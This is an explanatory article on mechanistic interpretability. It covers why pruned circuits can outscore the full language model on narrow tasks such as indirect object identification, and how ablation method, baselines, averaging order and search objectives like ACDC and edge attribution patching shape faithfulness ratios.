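# When a pruned subnetwork outperforms the whole model on a narrow task

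## What a circuit is, and what it means for one to score above the full model

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the internal parts of a trained neural network produce its outputs. In one common method, researchers pick a narrow task, look for the parts that seem to perform it, disable everything else, and test whether the remaining parts can still do the task. The full model is the trained network with nothing removed. A subnetwork is any subset of the full model's weights or components, run with the rest removed or replaced. A circuit is a subnetwork that researchers propose as an explanation of how the full model performs the task.

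A circuit usually does slightly worse than the full model, as one would expect given that it has fewer parts. But *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), a study of sentences whose opening words invite a wrong parse, reports one circuit that scored 0.20 and another that scored 3.48, on a scale where 1 means parity with the full model. The higher score is awkward because a circuit is meant to explain the full model, and one that outperforms the model seems to be behaving differently from it.

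### From prompt to logits

Most circuit research concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits its prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, called its embedding. A stack of layers then processes these vectors. Each layer typically contains several attention heads, which move information from one token position to another, and an MLP block, a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. Heads and MLP blocks are the components researchers most often keep or remove.

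*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each position as having a residual stream, a running vector that every component reads from and adds its output to. At any depth, the stream equals the embedding plus everything that earlier layers have written. The heads within a layer work in parallel, and their outputs add up. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable it is as the next token.

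Because the stream is a sum, so is the gap between two logits. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, write the gap between a right and a wrong answer as

logit(right) − logit(wrong) = (w·e + Σ w·aᵢ + Σ w·mₗ) / ρ

where e is the embedding, the aᵢ are the outputs of the heads, the mₗ are the outputs of the MLP blocks, w is the direction in the stream that separates the two answers, and ρ is the overall size of the final stream, by which the model divides before computing logits. Any term can be negative. Gao and Gao gave the language model Qwen3-4B twelve sentences with made-up labels such as "foo" and "bar", and asked it to label a thirteenth. The right label led by 0.68 nats on average (a nat is the unit of natural logarithms). Heads in the last six layers contributed +0.66 of that, heads in the nine layers before them +0.14, and the late MLP blocks −0.11. A component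 whose output lowers the score in this way, so that disabling it raises the score, is an opposing component.

### Running the circuit without the rest

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced a much-studied test case called indirect object identification (IOI). A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right next token is "Mary". The relevant wrong answer is "John", the name the prompt repeats. Wang and colleagues studied the task in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads each, and proposed a circuit of 26 heads.

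To run such a circuit, researchers feed a prompt to the full model and let the circuit's components compute as usual. They replace the output of every other component with a value that carries no information about the current prompt. This replacement is called ablation, and the list of which components to keep and which to remove is called the mask. A mask can also cover connections, so that a head's output reaches one later component but not another.

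Ablation methods differ in what they substitute for a component's output. Zero ablation sets the output to zero. Mean ablation sets it to the component's average output over a reference set of prompts. Resample ablation uses the component's output on one other prompt, usually one of the same form with a different right answer. The argument for resampling is that it only uses values the component really produces on some input. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy, perhaps because later components rely on the average output as a constant offset, so they used mean ablation instead. They averaged over sentences built from the same templates but with three unrelated names, which kept the grammar and removed the information about who gave what to whom. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that circuit scores shift even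 with ablation details that look insignificant.

### Scoring the circuit against the full model

A task metric measures performance on the task. The most familiar is accuracy, the share of prompts on which the right answer outranks the alternatives. Circuit researchers more often use the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. On the IOI prompt, that is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A logit difference of 3 means "Mary" is about twenty times as probable as "John".

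KL divergence compares the full model's next-token distribution P with the circuit's distribution Q by summing P(t) ln(P(t)/Q(t)) over all tokens t. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, whether the circuit is better or worse at the task than the full model. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, advise computing several metrics and trust the logit difference most when the metrics disagree.

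In the definition of Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, a circuit is faithful if one can ablate every connection outside it without changing the model's behaviour on the task. The usual way to put a number on this is the faithfulness ratio,

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the task metric (usually the logit difference), C is the circuit, N is the full model, and ∅ is the empty circuit, meaning the model with every component ablated. Subtracting m(∅) takes out whatever score the model would get with no information about the prompt. A ratio of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing, and a ratio of 1 means that circuit and full model score the same.

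*Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) notes that this normalisation typically keeps the ratio between 0 and 1, but the formula has no upper limit, so the ratio should not be read as the percentage of the model that the circuit explains. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built circuits on IOI from the connections that a standard search method scored as most helpful. The ratio, averaged over circuit sizes, was 1.85 in GPT-2 small and 3.20 in Gemma-2 2B. Values above 1 are therefore not unusual when a search favours helpful components.

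### A circuit at 133 percent

Suppose, as an invented example, that on the IOI prompt the helpful heads together add 4.0 to the logit difference, one opposing head subtracts 1.0, and the empty circuit scores 0. The full model then scores 3.0. A circuit that keeps the helpful heads and leaves out the opposing one scores 4.0, so its faithfulness ratio is (4.0 − 0) / (3.0 − 0), or 133%. The circuit scores higher because it omits the opposing head, not because it has an ability that the full model lacks. In *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*, Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) explain ratios above 1 the same way. They say that the full model's score reflects a balance between heads that help and heads that hinder, and that a circuit that fails to reproduce this balance can score higher than the full model.

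By the same arithmetic, a circuit can have a ratio of exactly 1 and still be incomplete. A circuit that drops the opposing head and a quarter of the helpful contribution scores 3.0, the same as the full model, because the two errors cancel. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a circuit can seem to recover all of the performance, or more, because the analysis found some of the helpful components and none of the opposing ones.

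In a real model, unlike in the example, one cannot predict a circuit's score just by adding up contributions measured in the full model. The sum is exact for any single run, but ablating a head changes the input to later components, and therefore their output. It also changes the divisor ρ. When Wang and colleagues ablated the heads that write the right name to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads compensated.

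The full model and the circuit both rank "Mary" above "John", so their accuracy is the same. The extra 1.0 in logit difference is an improvement by that metric, but a slight loss of fidelity to the full model by KL divergence. If these two names were the only possible answers, the probability of "Mary" would rise from 95.3% to 98.2%, and the KL divergence would be about 0.017 nats.

Leaving out the opposing head corrects an answer only where the full model was narrowly wrong. If the helpful heads add just 0.6 on some other prompt, the full model ends at −0.4 and answers "John", while the circuit ends at +0.6 and answers "Mary". The gain in accuracy depends on how many such prompts there are, and IOI has few. Over 100,000 examples, Wang and colleagues measured an average logit difference of 3.56 in GPT-2 small, and the correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them. Accuracy can therefore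 rise by at most 0.7 percentage points, while the logit difference has no such limit.

A circuit can score lower than the full model on average logit difference but higher on accuracy. For example, if the full model has logit differences of 6, 6 and −0.5 on three prompts and a circuit has 2, 2 and 0.5, the circuit's average is far lower, but it gets all three prompts right while the full model gets two.

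*Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) reports circuits that exceed the original model in margin and in accuracy. An IOI circuit of four connections in Gemma-3-1B had a ratio of 1.23, meaning a larger margin than the original model's, yet it chose the same name as that model on 99% of test examples. On subject-verb agreement, where the model must match a verb to its subject across an intervening noun, the median circuit was right 77.7% of the time and the median original model 76.4%. This small gain in accuracy may not hold in every run, since the figures are medians over 24 runs. Agreement was also the task on which the circuits' output distributions differed most from the original models'.

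### Frozen, masked and retrained subnetworks

Researchers use the word "subnetwork" for different kinds of objects, and what a high score can reveal depends on the kind. The IOI circuit comes from a frozen model, whose weights don't change after training, and its mask switches whole components or connections on and off. There are relatively few switches, since GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and, in the version of the graph that Senthil Kumar uses, 2,041 connections. If such a circuit beats the full model, the parts responsible were already in the trained model.

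A mask can instead apply to the individual weights inside the components, setting some to zero and leaving the rest frozen at their trained values. But GPT-2 small has about 117 million weights, and choosing which ones to keep is itself a way of fitting data. A head with half its weights masked may also compute something that the intact head never computed, so a high score is weaker evidence about the full model than it would be for a circuit of whole heads.

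In pruning followed by retraining, engineers delete weights, usually to make a network smaller and faster, and then train the remaining weights again. Research on "lottery tickets", small subnetworks that train well from their original starting weights, is part of this work. Because retraining changes the remaining weights, it can raise the score by itself, and the result may have little to do with how the original network performed the task.

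Senthil Kumar's circuits fall between these cases. The method removes connections and keeps the original weights frozen. After each cut, it trains a small add-on, called an adapter, to reproduce the original model's outputs through the remaining connections. Without this training, the same search ended with larger circuits in 29 of 32 settings. Senthil Kumar trained the adapter on the original model's output distribution rather than on the right answers, because training on the answers could let it relearn the task through whatever connections were left. Still, the ratio of 1.23 comes from an adapted model, and anyone comparing it with a ratio from a frozen model should mention that difference.

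### Three readings of an excess

If the 133% comes from a frozen model and the measurement is sound, one explanation is that pruning removed interference, meaning contributions that serve other inputs or tasks but lower performance on this one. The opposing head in the example might suppress any name the model is about to repeat, which could help on ordinary text but hurt on IOI prompts. If so, the circuit really is better at the narrow task, and the gain should persist on new prompts of the same kind.

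Another possible explanation is metric overfitting, in which the search finds a mask that scores well on its own metric and prompts but doesn't reflect what the full model does. With 144 heads, there are about 2 × 10⁴³ possible masks. When a search tries many of them on a hundred prompts, the best score will be partly due to luck. Even without luck, a search that rewards a high logit difference favors dropping every head that lowers it, whatever role that head plays in the full model.

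The circuit may also be an unfaithful explanation, reaching its score by a different computation from the full model's. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) separates how well a circuit does the task from how closely it replicates the model. One of its measures of replication is the absolute gap between the circuit's score and the full model's. By that measure, the circuit at 4.0 is as far from the full model as a circuit at 2.0. Closing the gap would not show that a circuit is faithful, either. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared pairs of candidate circuits on four language-model tasks, using a faithfulness score based on KL divergence. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the search method, the candidate with the better faithfulness score reproduced the intact model's behaviour less well.

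These readings are compatible because they concern different things: what the omitted part was doing, how the search arrived at the mask, and what the researcher claims about the result. The opposing head in the example could fit all of them. It interferes on IOI, the search drops it because doing so raises the score, and a circuit without it misdescribes the full model.

Something similar happens in Qwen3-4B, where Gao and Gao found 24 heads, which they call brakes, that write against whichever label the model saw most recently. Ablating them raised the margin by 1.39 nats, nearly tripling it, while ablating 24 random heads raised it by 0.22. The brakes therefore lower the score on the task metric, but without them the model leans towards whichever label came last in the prompt. The higher average is real, but a circuit that left out the brakes to obtain it would also lose the full model's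 correction for the order of its examples.

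## Checking that the higher score does not come from the measurement

A faithfulness ratio depends on both the mask and how it is run. Two researchers can take the same heads in the same model and get 133% and 90% because they ablated the rest of the network differently. The easiest way to check a surprising ratio is to keep the circuit fixed and vary the measurement.

### Six choices behind one percentage

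In 2024 Miller and colleagues broke the description of an ablation into six choices. The right-hand column lists the choices Wang and colleagues made when they tested their IOI circuit.

| Choice | Options | Original IOI test |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | layers, heads and MLP blocks, single neurons | attention heads |
| What to ablate | nodes (a component's whole output), edges (that output as one later component receives it), or whole paths from input to output | nodes |
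| Replacement value | zero, noise, a mean, or the value from another prompt | mean over prompts with three unrelated names |
| Token positions | all positions, or only those the circuit lists | listed positions |
| Direction | run the normal prompt and replace activations, or run an altered prompt and restore normal ones | normal prompt |
| Set | the circuit, or everything outside it | everything outside it |

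Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

The direction of patching can affect the result even when both versions seem to test whether the circuit is enough. If a researcher runs an altered prompt and pastes in the circuit's normal activations, those activations come from a run of the full model, so components outside the circuit have already influenced them. Ablating everything outside the circuit on a normal prompt removes that influence.

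### Nodes or edges

Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit recovered 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference. They described the circuit as a set of connections between heads but tested it by ablating nodes. Node ablation leaves all connections among the circuit's 26 heads in place, including ones the proposed circuit doesn't contain.

Miller and colleagues ablated those connections as well, still using mean ablation and the listed token positions. The median score rose well above 100%, and the average was close to 150%. The only change was the removal of unlisted connections between kept heads, so those connections must, on balance, have been reducing the margin. Miller and colleagues argue that anyone who specifies a circuit as edges should test it by ablating edges. By that standard, the higher score comes from the better test of the published hypothesis, and the 87% came from testing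 a larger circuit than the published one.

Edge ablation doesn't always raise the score. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that, in models of 410 million parameters or more, circuits kept 35–90% accuracy when source components were zero-ablated but at most 0.5% when edges were. Cutting more connections removes helpful connections as well as harmful ones, and the net effect on the score depends on the circuit and on what replaces the cut connections.

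### The replacement value

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two effects of replacing a component's value. The replacement deletes the component's information about the current prompt, and it can also insert misleading information, which they call spoofing. Their example is a classifier with two inputs and two labels that depends entirely on one component. Without that component's information, the classifier should give each label a probability of 50%, but if the replacement is the component's value from the other input, the classifier puts all its probability on the wrong label.

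This difference is clear in a task where Pythia 2.8B, a language model, has to name which of three sports an athlete plays. When Miller and colleagues mean-ablated the whole model, accuracy was about 33%, which is chance. When they instead used values from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, accuracy fell to 0%, and the circuit proposed for the task also scored 0%. Resample ablation also gave lower scores than mean ablation on IOI, though the difference was statistically significant only for nodes.

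Zero ablation also destroys information that is the same on every prompt. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program that computes the proportion of x's so far in a string. One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens. Positions don't change between prompts, so resample ablation leaves them intact and the circuit doesn't need the connection, whereas zero ablation erases them and makes the connection essential. Earlier researchers had searched with resample ablation but took the zero-ablation circuit as the right answer, so their search methods seemed to fail. When Miller and colleagues used the same type of ablation for both, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

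They conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. Mueller and colleagues make the same point about the altered prompt. If it swaps in a random name, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random one rather than producing the right name unaided.

More recent work shows how far this can move a ratio above 1. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) scored fixed circuits under three replacement rules and computed a separate empty-circuit baseline for each rule. Some circuits were built by hand, and others came from ACDC, which tries removing connections one at a time; Edge Pruning, which learns an on-off gate for each connection; or EAP-IG, which estimates each connection's effect from gradients. The docstring task asks a small four-layer model to name the next argument in a Python function's documentation.

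| Circuit | Mean | Resample | Learned constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, hand-built | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 |
| IOI, ACDC | 1.167 | 0.887 | 0.869 |
| IOI, Edge Pruning | 1.486 | 1.002 | 0.971 |
| Docstring, hand-built | 1.017 | 0.765 | 0.998 |
| Docstring, EAP-IG | 0.651 | 0.842 | 1.043 |

The Edge Pruning circuits outscore the full model by almost half under mean ablation but only match it under resample ablation. This may be partly because Zhang and colleagues chose the smallest circuits that scored at least 0.85 on validation prompts under resample ablation, which did not require the mean-ablation score to be near 1. However, EAP-IG has its lowest score under mean ablation, so mean ablation does not always give higher scores.

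The table shows that the claim "this circuit outperforms the model by 49%" is incomplete without the replacement rule. The first three rows don't prove that the excess is an artefact, because resample ablation can itself do damage through spoofing, which could cancel a real gain from removing interference.

Small circuits may be more sensitive to the choice of substitute values, because more of the network runs on them. Senthil Kumar evaluated circuits using activations from paired altered prompts as substitutes, then switched to mean ablation. Docstring circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B fell to an accuracy of 0.00, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. The frozen circuits that held up when the substitution method changed generally kept most of the network's connections.

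Comparisons between circuits can also depend on the ablation method. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports a small advantage for circuits tested on the same band of inputs they came from. The advantage was statistically significant in every model under resample ablation and in none under mean ablation. Under zero ablation it disappeared, and in two models it reversed.

Some results hold up when the replacement rule changes. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranks heads in GPT-2 small by how likely they are to be backups, meaning heads that take over when others fail. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, the ranking's accuracy stayed between 0.941 and 0.974 under zero, mean, resample and Gaussian replacement. Ranking heads by ablating them one at a time gave 0.603 to 0.753 under the same four rules.

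### Token positions and the size of the mean

A circuit may include a head only at certain positions, such as the second mention of the repeated name. A position-specific test keeps the head's output there and replaces it everywhere else. A test that is not position-specific keeps the head's output at every position, so it keeps more of the model.

On IOI, Miller and colleagues got consistently lower scores when they ignored the listed positions, which suggests that the circuit's heads were doing something unhelpful elsewhere in the prompt. On the docstring task, the position-specific test gave the lower scores, apparently because the heads do useful work at positions that the circuit leaves out. Stefan Heimersheim and Jett Janiak, who found the docstring circuit, had reported that it slightly outperformed the whole model, with 58% accuracy against 56%. They had ablated nodes, using values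 from other prompts and without distinguishing positions. Most of the alternatives that Miller and colleagues tried would have given quite a different result.

Results from mean ablation also depend on how many prompts the mean is taken over, which papers often don't report. Wang and colleagues used around seven per sentence template. Miller and colleagues found that the IOI score rose steadily as they added more, probably because a mean over a few prompts still carries traces of the particular names in them. A mean over one prompt is the same as resample ablation, so it makes sense that small samples give lower scores here. Zhang and colleagues averaged over 128 prompts for IOI, and Li and Janson averaged over 20,000 when they ablated single components.

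IOI prompts differ in length, so even with 20,000 prompts, a position that only one prompt reaches would have a mean equal to that prompt's own activation. Li and Janson avoided this by pooling all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt.

The mix of prompts also affects the average score. Miller and colleagues got higher scores on prompts that mention the repeated name first ("When John and Mary went to the store, John…") than on prompts that mention it second, so changing the proportions of the two changes the average even if the circuit stays the same.

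### Can a learned replacement value add performance?

Zero and the mean are both guesses at a neutral value. Li and Janson proposed learning one instead, a method they call optimal ablation. For a component A they look for the constant

a* = argminₐ E[ L( M(X; A = a), M(X) ) ]

where M(X) is the full model's output on prompt X, M(X; A = a) is its output with A fixed at a, and L is a loss, here KL divergence. In practice they start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent. By construction, no other replacement that ignores the prompt can give a lower expected loss.

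For the median component of GPT-2 small on IOI, the loss under optimal ablation was 33% of the loss under mean ablation, 18% of that under resample ablation and 11% of that under zero ablation. Since all four methods remove the same information, Li and Janson attribute the extra loss under the other three to spoofing.

A constant chosen by training could do some of the task itself. It can't carry the information that the answer to a particular prompt is "Mary", and if each name is right as often as it is wrong, a constant that directly favours "Mary" gains nothing on average. On a task where one answer is usually correct, though, it can help by acting as a bias towards that answer. It can also change what later components do, or shrink the final stream, whose size the model divides by before computing logits.

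Li and Janson concede that optimal ablation may bring out mechanisms that the model wasn't using for the task. They think this is unlikely on complex tasks, because the model would be wasting capacity on unused mechanisms. That argument is weaker for IOI, because GPT-2 small has backup heads that become active on this task when other heads are ablated.

The appendix to *Optimal ablation for interpretability* also tests whether learned constants can make arbitrary parts of the model perform the task, by comparing random circuits of 400 to 500 connections with circuits that a search had optimised. On IOI, the random circuits had an average loss of 2.723 with learned constants, against 0.176 for the optimised circuit. So the constants can't make arbitrary parts perform the task, but they did help the random circuits, whose loss under mean ablation was 4.529. The constants were trained for only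 200 batches in this test, compared with 10,000 in a full run, although a smaller check suggested that random circuits gained little from more training. The experiment doesn't show how much the constants improve a circuit that is already good, which is what matters when a circuit outperforms the whole model.

The score depends heavily on what the constants are trained to match. If a researcher fits them to the full model's output distribution, the loss is lowest when the circuit and the model agree, so training pulls the score towards 1 and doesn't reward beating the model. The circuit's logit difference can still end up higher than the model's, as it did for the docstring circuit, which scored 1.043. But this pull may partly explain a ratio that drops from 1.49 to 0.97 under learned constants. If the researcher fits the constants to the right answers instead, there is no such pull, and any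 excess over the full model comes from the mask and the constants together.

Li and Janson use one constant per component, shared by every connection that leaves it. They note that a separate constant for each connection would add many more parameters and might increase what the model can compute. Zhang and colleagues also used one constant per component, and they chose and scored their constants on prompts outside the training set. A researcher who uses learned constants should take both precautions.

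### Baselines and averages

The remaining choices come after the model has run. Suppose that the circuit's average logit difference is 3.0 and the full model's is 2.5. The plain ratio, which Miller and colleagues used for IOI, is 3.0 / 2.5 = 120%. If the empty circuit scores 1.5 and the researcher subtracts that from both, the ratio becomes (3.0 − 1.5) / (2.5 − 1.5) = 150%. The circuit leads by 0.5 either way, but the subtraction has shrunk the quantity that 0.5 is divided by. In general,

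f − 1 = (m(C) − m(N)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

so as long as the full model beats the empty circuit, the baseline can't create an excess or remove one. It can only stretch or compress it. With a baseline of 2.4 the same circuit would score 600%. With a baseline of −1.5, as might happen when the replacement values come from prompts with the opposite answer, it would score 112.5%. The baseline depends on the replacement rule, so a researcher has to measure it again for each one.

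The order of averaging can change both the size of the circuit's apparent advantage over the model and whether there is one at all. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4.0 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3.5 and 1.5. Averaging first gives 2.5 for the circuit and 2.25 for the model, a ratio of 111%. Dividing first gives 87.5% on one prompt and 300% on the other, which average to 194%. Dividing first gives great weight to prompts on which the model was nearly undecided. If the circuit's logit difference on the second prompt were 0.8 instead of 1.5, the ratio of means would be 96% and the mean of ratios 124%, so only the mean of ratios would show an advantage for the circuit.

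Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences across prompts, then divided the circuit's average by the model's. Miller and colleagues recomputed the IOI score by dividing for each prompt and then averaging, and got substantially higher percentages. Some single prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent, as happens when the model's own logit difference is close to zero. For example, a circuit at 2.0 and a model at 0.01 give 20,000%. If the model gets a prompt wrong at −0.4 and the circuit corrects it to +0.6, the ratio is −150%, so the correction lowers the average.

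Averaging first is the safer default, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines faithfulness this way, with the baseline subtracted. But a ratio of averages can hide how badly a circuit fits individual prompts. Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual examples, and they argue that a good circuit should show little variation. Otherwise, its score may come partly from very high and very low values that cancel out.

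### What to report with the ratio

Anyone reporting a ratio above 1 should state all six choices from the table at the start of this section, the number and kind of prompts behind any mean, and the order of averaging. They should also report the three raw scores, m(C), m(N) and m(∅), which fit on one line and let a reader recompute the ratio with or without the baseline. Quartiles of the per-prompt difference between circuit and model are a better measure of spread than quartiles of the per-prompt ratio, because the ratio can become very large when the model barely favors one answer over another.

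A report of the margin should also include accuracy. Zhang and colleagues' figures for agreement with the model imply that the Edge Pruning circuits on IOI had an accuracy of about 98.2% under mean ablation, against 99.1% for the full model. The circuits were therefore slightly worse at choosing the right name, despite their ratio of 1.486. Under resample ablation, their accuracy was only about 93.6%, although their ratio of 1.002 suggested parity.

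The higher score should also appear under at least two kinds of ablation. Li and Subramani (2026) ran their main experiments in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* with zero ablation, and their conclusions held when they repeated the experiments with mean ablation. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) similarly compares removing fixed sets of heads with patching them in two directions. It also helps to test a comparison set of components. In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a study of low-resource languages, a comparison set of heads kept more of Llama-3B's accuracy on several languages than any other set when everything else was set to zero. But knocking out those heads did far less damage than knocking out the proposed circuit. According to the paper, a high score under zero ablation can reflect redundancy or the removal of interfering heads.

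When two ablation methods give different values for how much a circuit outperforms its model, choosing the method that yields the more pleasing circuit can bias the result. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes such a choice. In its early experiments, good scores were much easier to get with activation patching, but the resulting circuits were unsatisfying, and mean ablation led to more complete ones. That is a reasonable ground for preferring mean ablation when the aim is explanation. A report claiming that a circuit outperforms its model should include both scores and state which ablation method produced each.

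## Deciding whether the circuit should perform best or match the model

A circuit search discards parts of a network while trying to keep some quantity high or low. If that quantity is the task score, the search is free to discard parts that lower the score, so the circuit will probably outscore the full model. If it is the distance between the circuit's output and the full model's, outperforming the model counts as an error. The choice of quantity can be as small as one line of an algorithm, but it often determines whether the circuit will outperform the model.

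### Cutting one connection at a time

The effect is easiest to see in ACDC, the method that tries removing connections one at a time. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced it to automate experiments that researchers had been doing by hand. A run needs a set of normal prompts, a matching set of altered prompts in which the task doesn't arise, and a threshold τ greater than zero.

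1. Set the current subnetwork H equal to the full model G, and order its components from the output back to the input.
2. Take the first component and go through the connections that feed into it, beginning with those from later layers.
3. Cut one connection provisionally, by replacing what it carries with its value on the altered prompt. Call the result H′.
4. Make the cut permanent if D(G‖H′) − D(G‖H) < τ, where D is the KL divergence from the full model's next-token distribution, averaged over prompts. Otherwise restore the connection.
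5. Repeat for every remaining connection and component. The connections still in place at the end are the circuit.

A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit. On IOI, with τ = 0.0575, ACDC kept nine attention heads, all from the 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by hand. It kept none of that circuit's negative heads, which lower the logit of the correct name.

### When the search rewards logit difference

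Step 4 is the only line that has to change if a researcher wants to use the task metric instead. With m for the logit difference, the rule becomes: make the cut permanent if

m(H) − m(H′) < τ

so a connection survives only if cutting it costs at least τ. Cutting an opposing connection raises the logit difference, which makes the left-hand side negative, and a negative number is below every positive threshold. In the invented example of the 133% circuit, cutting the opposing head takes the score from 3.0 to 4.0, and the left-hand side is −1.0. Lowering τ makes the search more careful about helpful connections but gives no protection to opposing ones.

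Whether a connection is kept depends on its effect when it is tested. A connection that lowers the score in the full model might raise it after earlier cuts, and could then be kept. On IOI, however, Conmy and colleagues did not find the negative heads at any threshold when they optimised the logit difference.

Some of the resulting circuits, all of them small, had logit differences above 15, compared with 4.11 for the full model in their setup. Conmy and colleagues call this over-optimisation and regard a circuit that performs the task more strongly than the original model as inaccurate. Replacing KL divergence with the task metric also lowered ACDC's score for picking out the connections in the published circuits, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.5 is chance. The score fell from 0.869 to 0.589 on IOI and from 0.853 to 0.461 on the greater-than task, in which GPT-2 small completes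 "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. The published circuits are an imperfect standard, since people assembled them by hand and may have included needless connections or missed important ones.

### When the search penalises distance from the model

KL divergence rises when the circuit moves away from the full model in either direction, so pruning by KL divergence can keep an opposing component in the circuit. This is less effective when the model is already confident, because a larger margin then changes the probabilities very little. In the earlier two-name example, removing either the opposing head or the helpful head shifts the logit difference by 1.0, but removing the opposing head raises the KL divergence by only 0.017 nats, compared with 0.031 for the helpful head. At a threshold of 0.02, the search would therefore keep the helpful head and discard the opposing one.

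This may partly explain why Conmy and colleagues, using KL divergence, recovered the negative heads only at very small thresholds. At τ = 0.00398, ACDC kept 443 of GPT-2 small's 32,923 connections, including ones between the negative heads. It also kept several heads that Wang and colleagues had not listed. (These thresholds are not directly comparable with the example's, because ACDC tests each of a head's connections separately.) Keeping the opposing parts therefore meant keeping a much larger circuit, which gives a researcher more to explain.

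The rule can also discard an opposing head because of an earlier mistake. Suppose previous cuts have removed 1.0 of helpful contribution, leaving the circuit at 2.0. Cutting the opposing head now brings it back to 3.0. In the two-name example, this reduces the divergence to zero, so the search will make the cut at any threshold. With a full vocabulary, the probabilities of other tokens might show that the circuit still differs from the model, but the rule doesn't guarantee this.

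A search for a circuit that matches the model can also find one that outperforms it. On the docstring task, a circuit of 258 connections that ACDC found using KL divergence had a mean logit difference of 0.58, compared with 0.48 for the full model. A circuit of 98 connections that ACDC found by rewarding logit difference scored only 0.32. The second search removed more connections, and it could remove any connection whose loss lowered performance by less than the threshold. A circuit's outperforming the model is therefore weak evidence about which objective a paper used, and readers should check the paper itself.

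An obvious compromise is to keep the logit difference but ask the circuit to match the model's value. Conmy and colleagues tried this by making a cut permanent if

|m(H′) − m(G)| − |m(H) − m(G)| < τ

and found it unstable. In one run of an early version, the subnetwork's logit difference went as high as 5.0 and as low as 1.5, while the model's was 3.55. Whenever the subnetwork is above the model, cutting a helpful connection brings it closer, so the search throws away parts that it would have kept if the subnetwork had been below. The outcome then depends heavily on the order of the tests. Another variant kept any connection whose removal changed the logit difference by at least τ in either direction. That rule would retain strong opposing connections, but on IOI it recovered the published circuit even less well than rewarding logit difference did. Conmy and colleagues concluded that KL divergence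 was the least flawed option they had tried.

### Estimating every connection at once

ACDC runs the model again for each connection it tests, and the larger searches in GPT-2 small sometimes took several hours. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of every connection from two forward passes and one backward pass. For a connection from component u to component v, the estimate is

score(u→v) = (aᵤ − a′ᵤ) · ∂m/∂aᵥ

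where aᵤ is u's output on the normal prompt, a′ᵤ is its output on the altered prompt, and ∂m/∂aᵥ is the slope of the metric with respect to v's input, measured on the normal prompt. The product approximates how far m would fall if the connection carried the altered value. A positive score marks a helpful connection and a negative score an opposing one.

The formula treats the model's response as a straight line. Suppose the metric climbs from 0 to 2 as a connection's value moves away from the altered one, then levels off before reaching the normal one. The slope at the normal value is zero, so EAP scores the connection at 0, although cutting it would cost 2. The integrated-gradients variant, EAP-IG, averages the slope over Z points between the two values:

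score(u→v) = (aᵤ − a′ᵤ) · (1/Z) Σ ∂m/∂aᵥ, with each slope measured at a′ + (z/Z)(a − a′)

Mueller and colleagues used Z = 5. One version of the method moves each layer's activations along this path. Another version, which takes less compute, moves only the input embeddings and lets the network calculate everything after them.

Hsu and colleagues point out that EAP struggles when the metric's slope is zero. KL divergence from the full model is at its minimum on the normal prompt, so its slope there is zero in every direction and every connection scores 0. Plain EAP therefore needs a metric like the logit difference, which produces scores that distinguish helpful connections from opposing ones. EAP-IG can use KL divergence because its intermediate points lie away from the minimum.

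### Sorting by sign or by size

After scoring every connection, the researcher has to decide which ones to keep. Suppose a model has four connections with effects of +2.0, −1.0, +0.8 and +0.2, and these effects add up. The full model scores 2.0 and the empty circuit scores 0. The −1.0 connection ranks last by signed score but second by magnitude.

| Connections kept | Ratio, sorted by signed score | Ratio, sorted by magnitude |
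|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Both columns come from the same model, scores and ablation. In the first column, the circuits with two and three connections outperform the model, but no circuit in the second column does.

Mueller and colleagues argue that researchers have used the word "faithfulness" for two aims: finding the parts that raise performance, and finding every part with a measurable effect, good or bad. Their benchmark, MIB, has a separate score for each. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of the faithfulness ratio f as the circuit grows, and the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1:

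CPR = ∫₀¹ f(Cₖ) dk  CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

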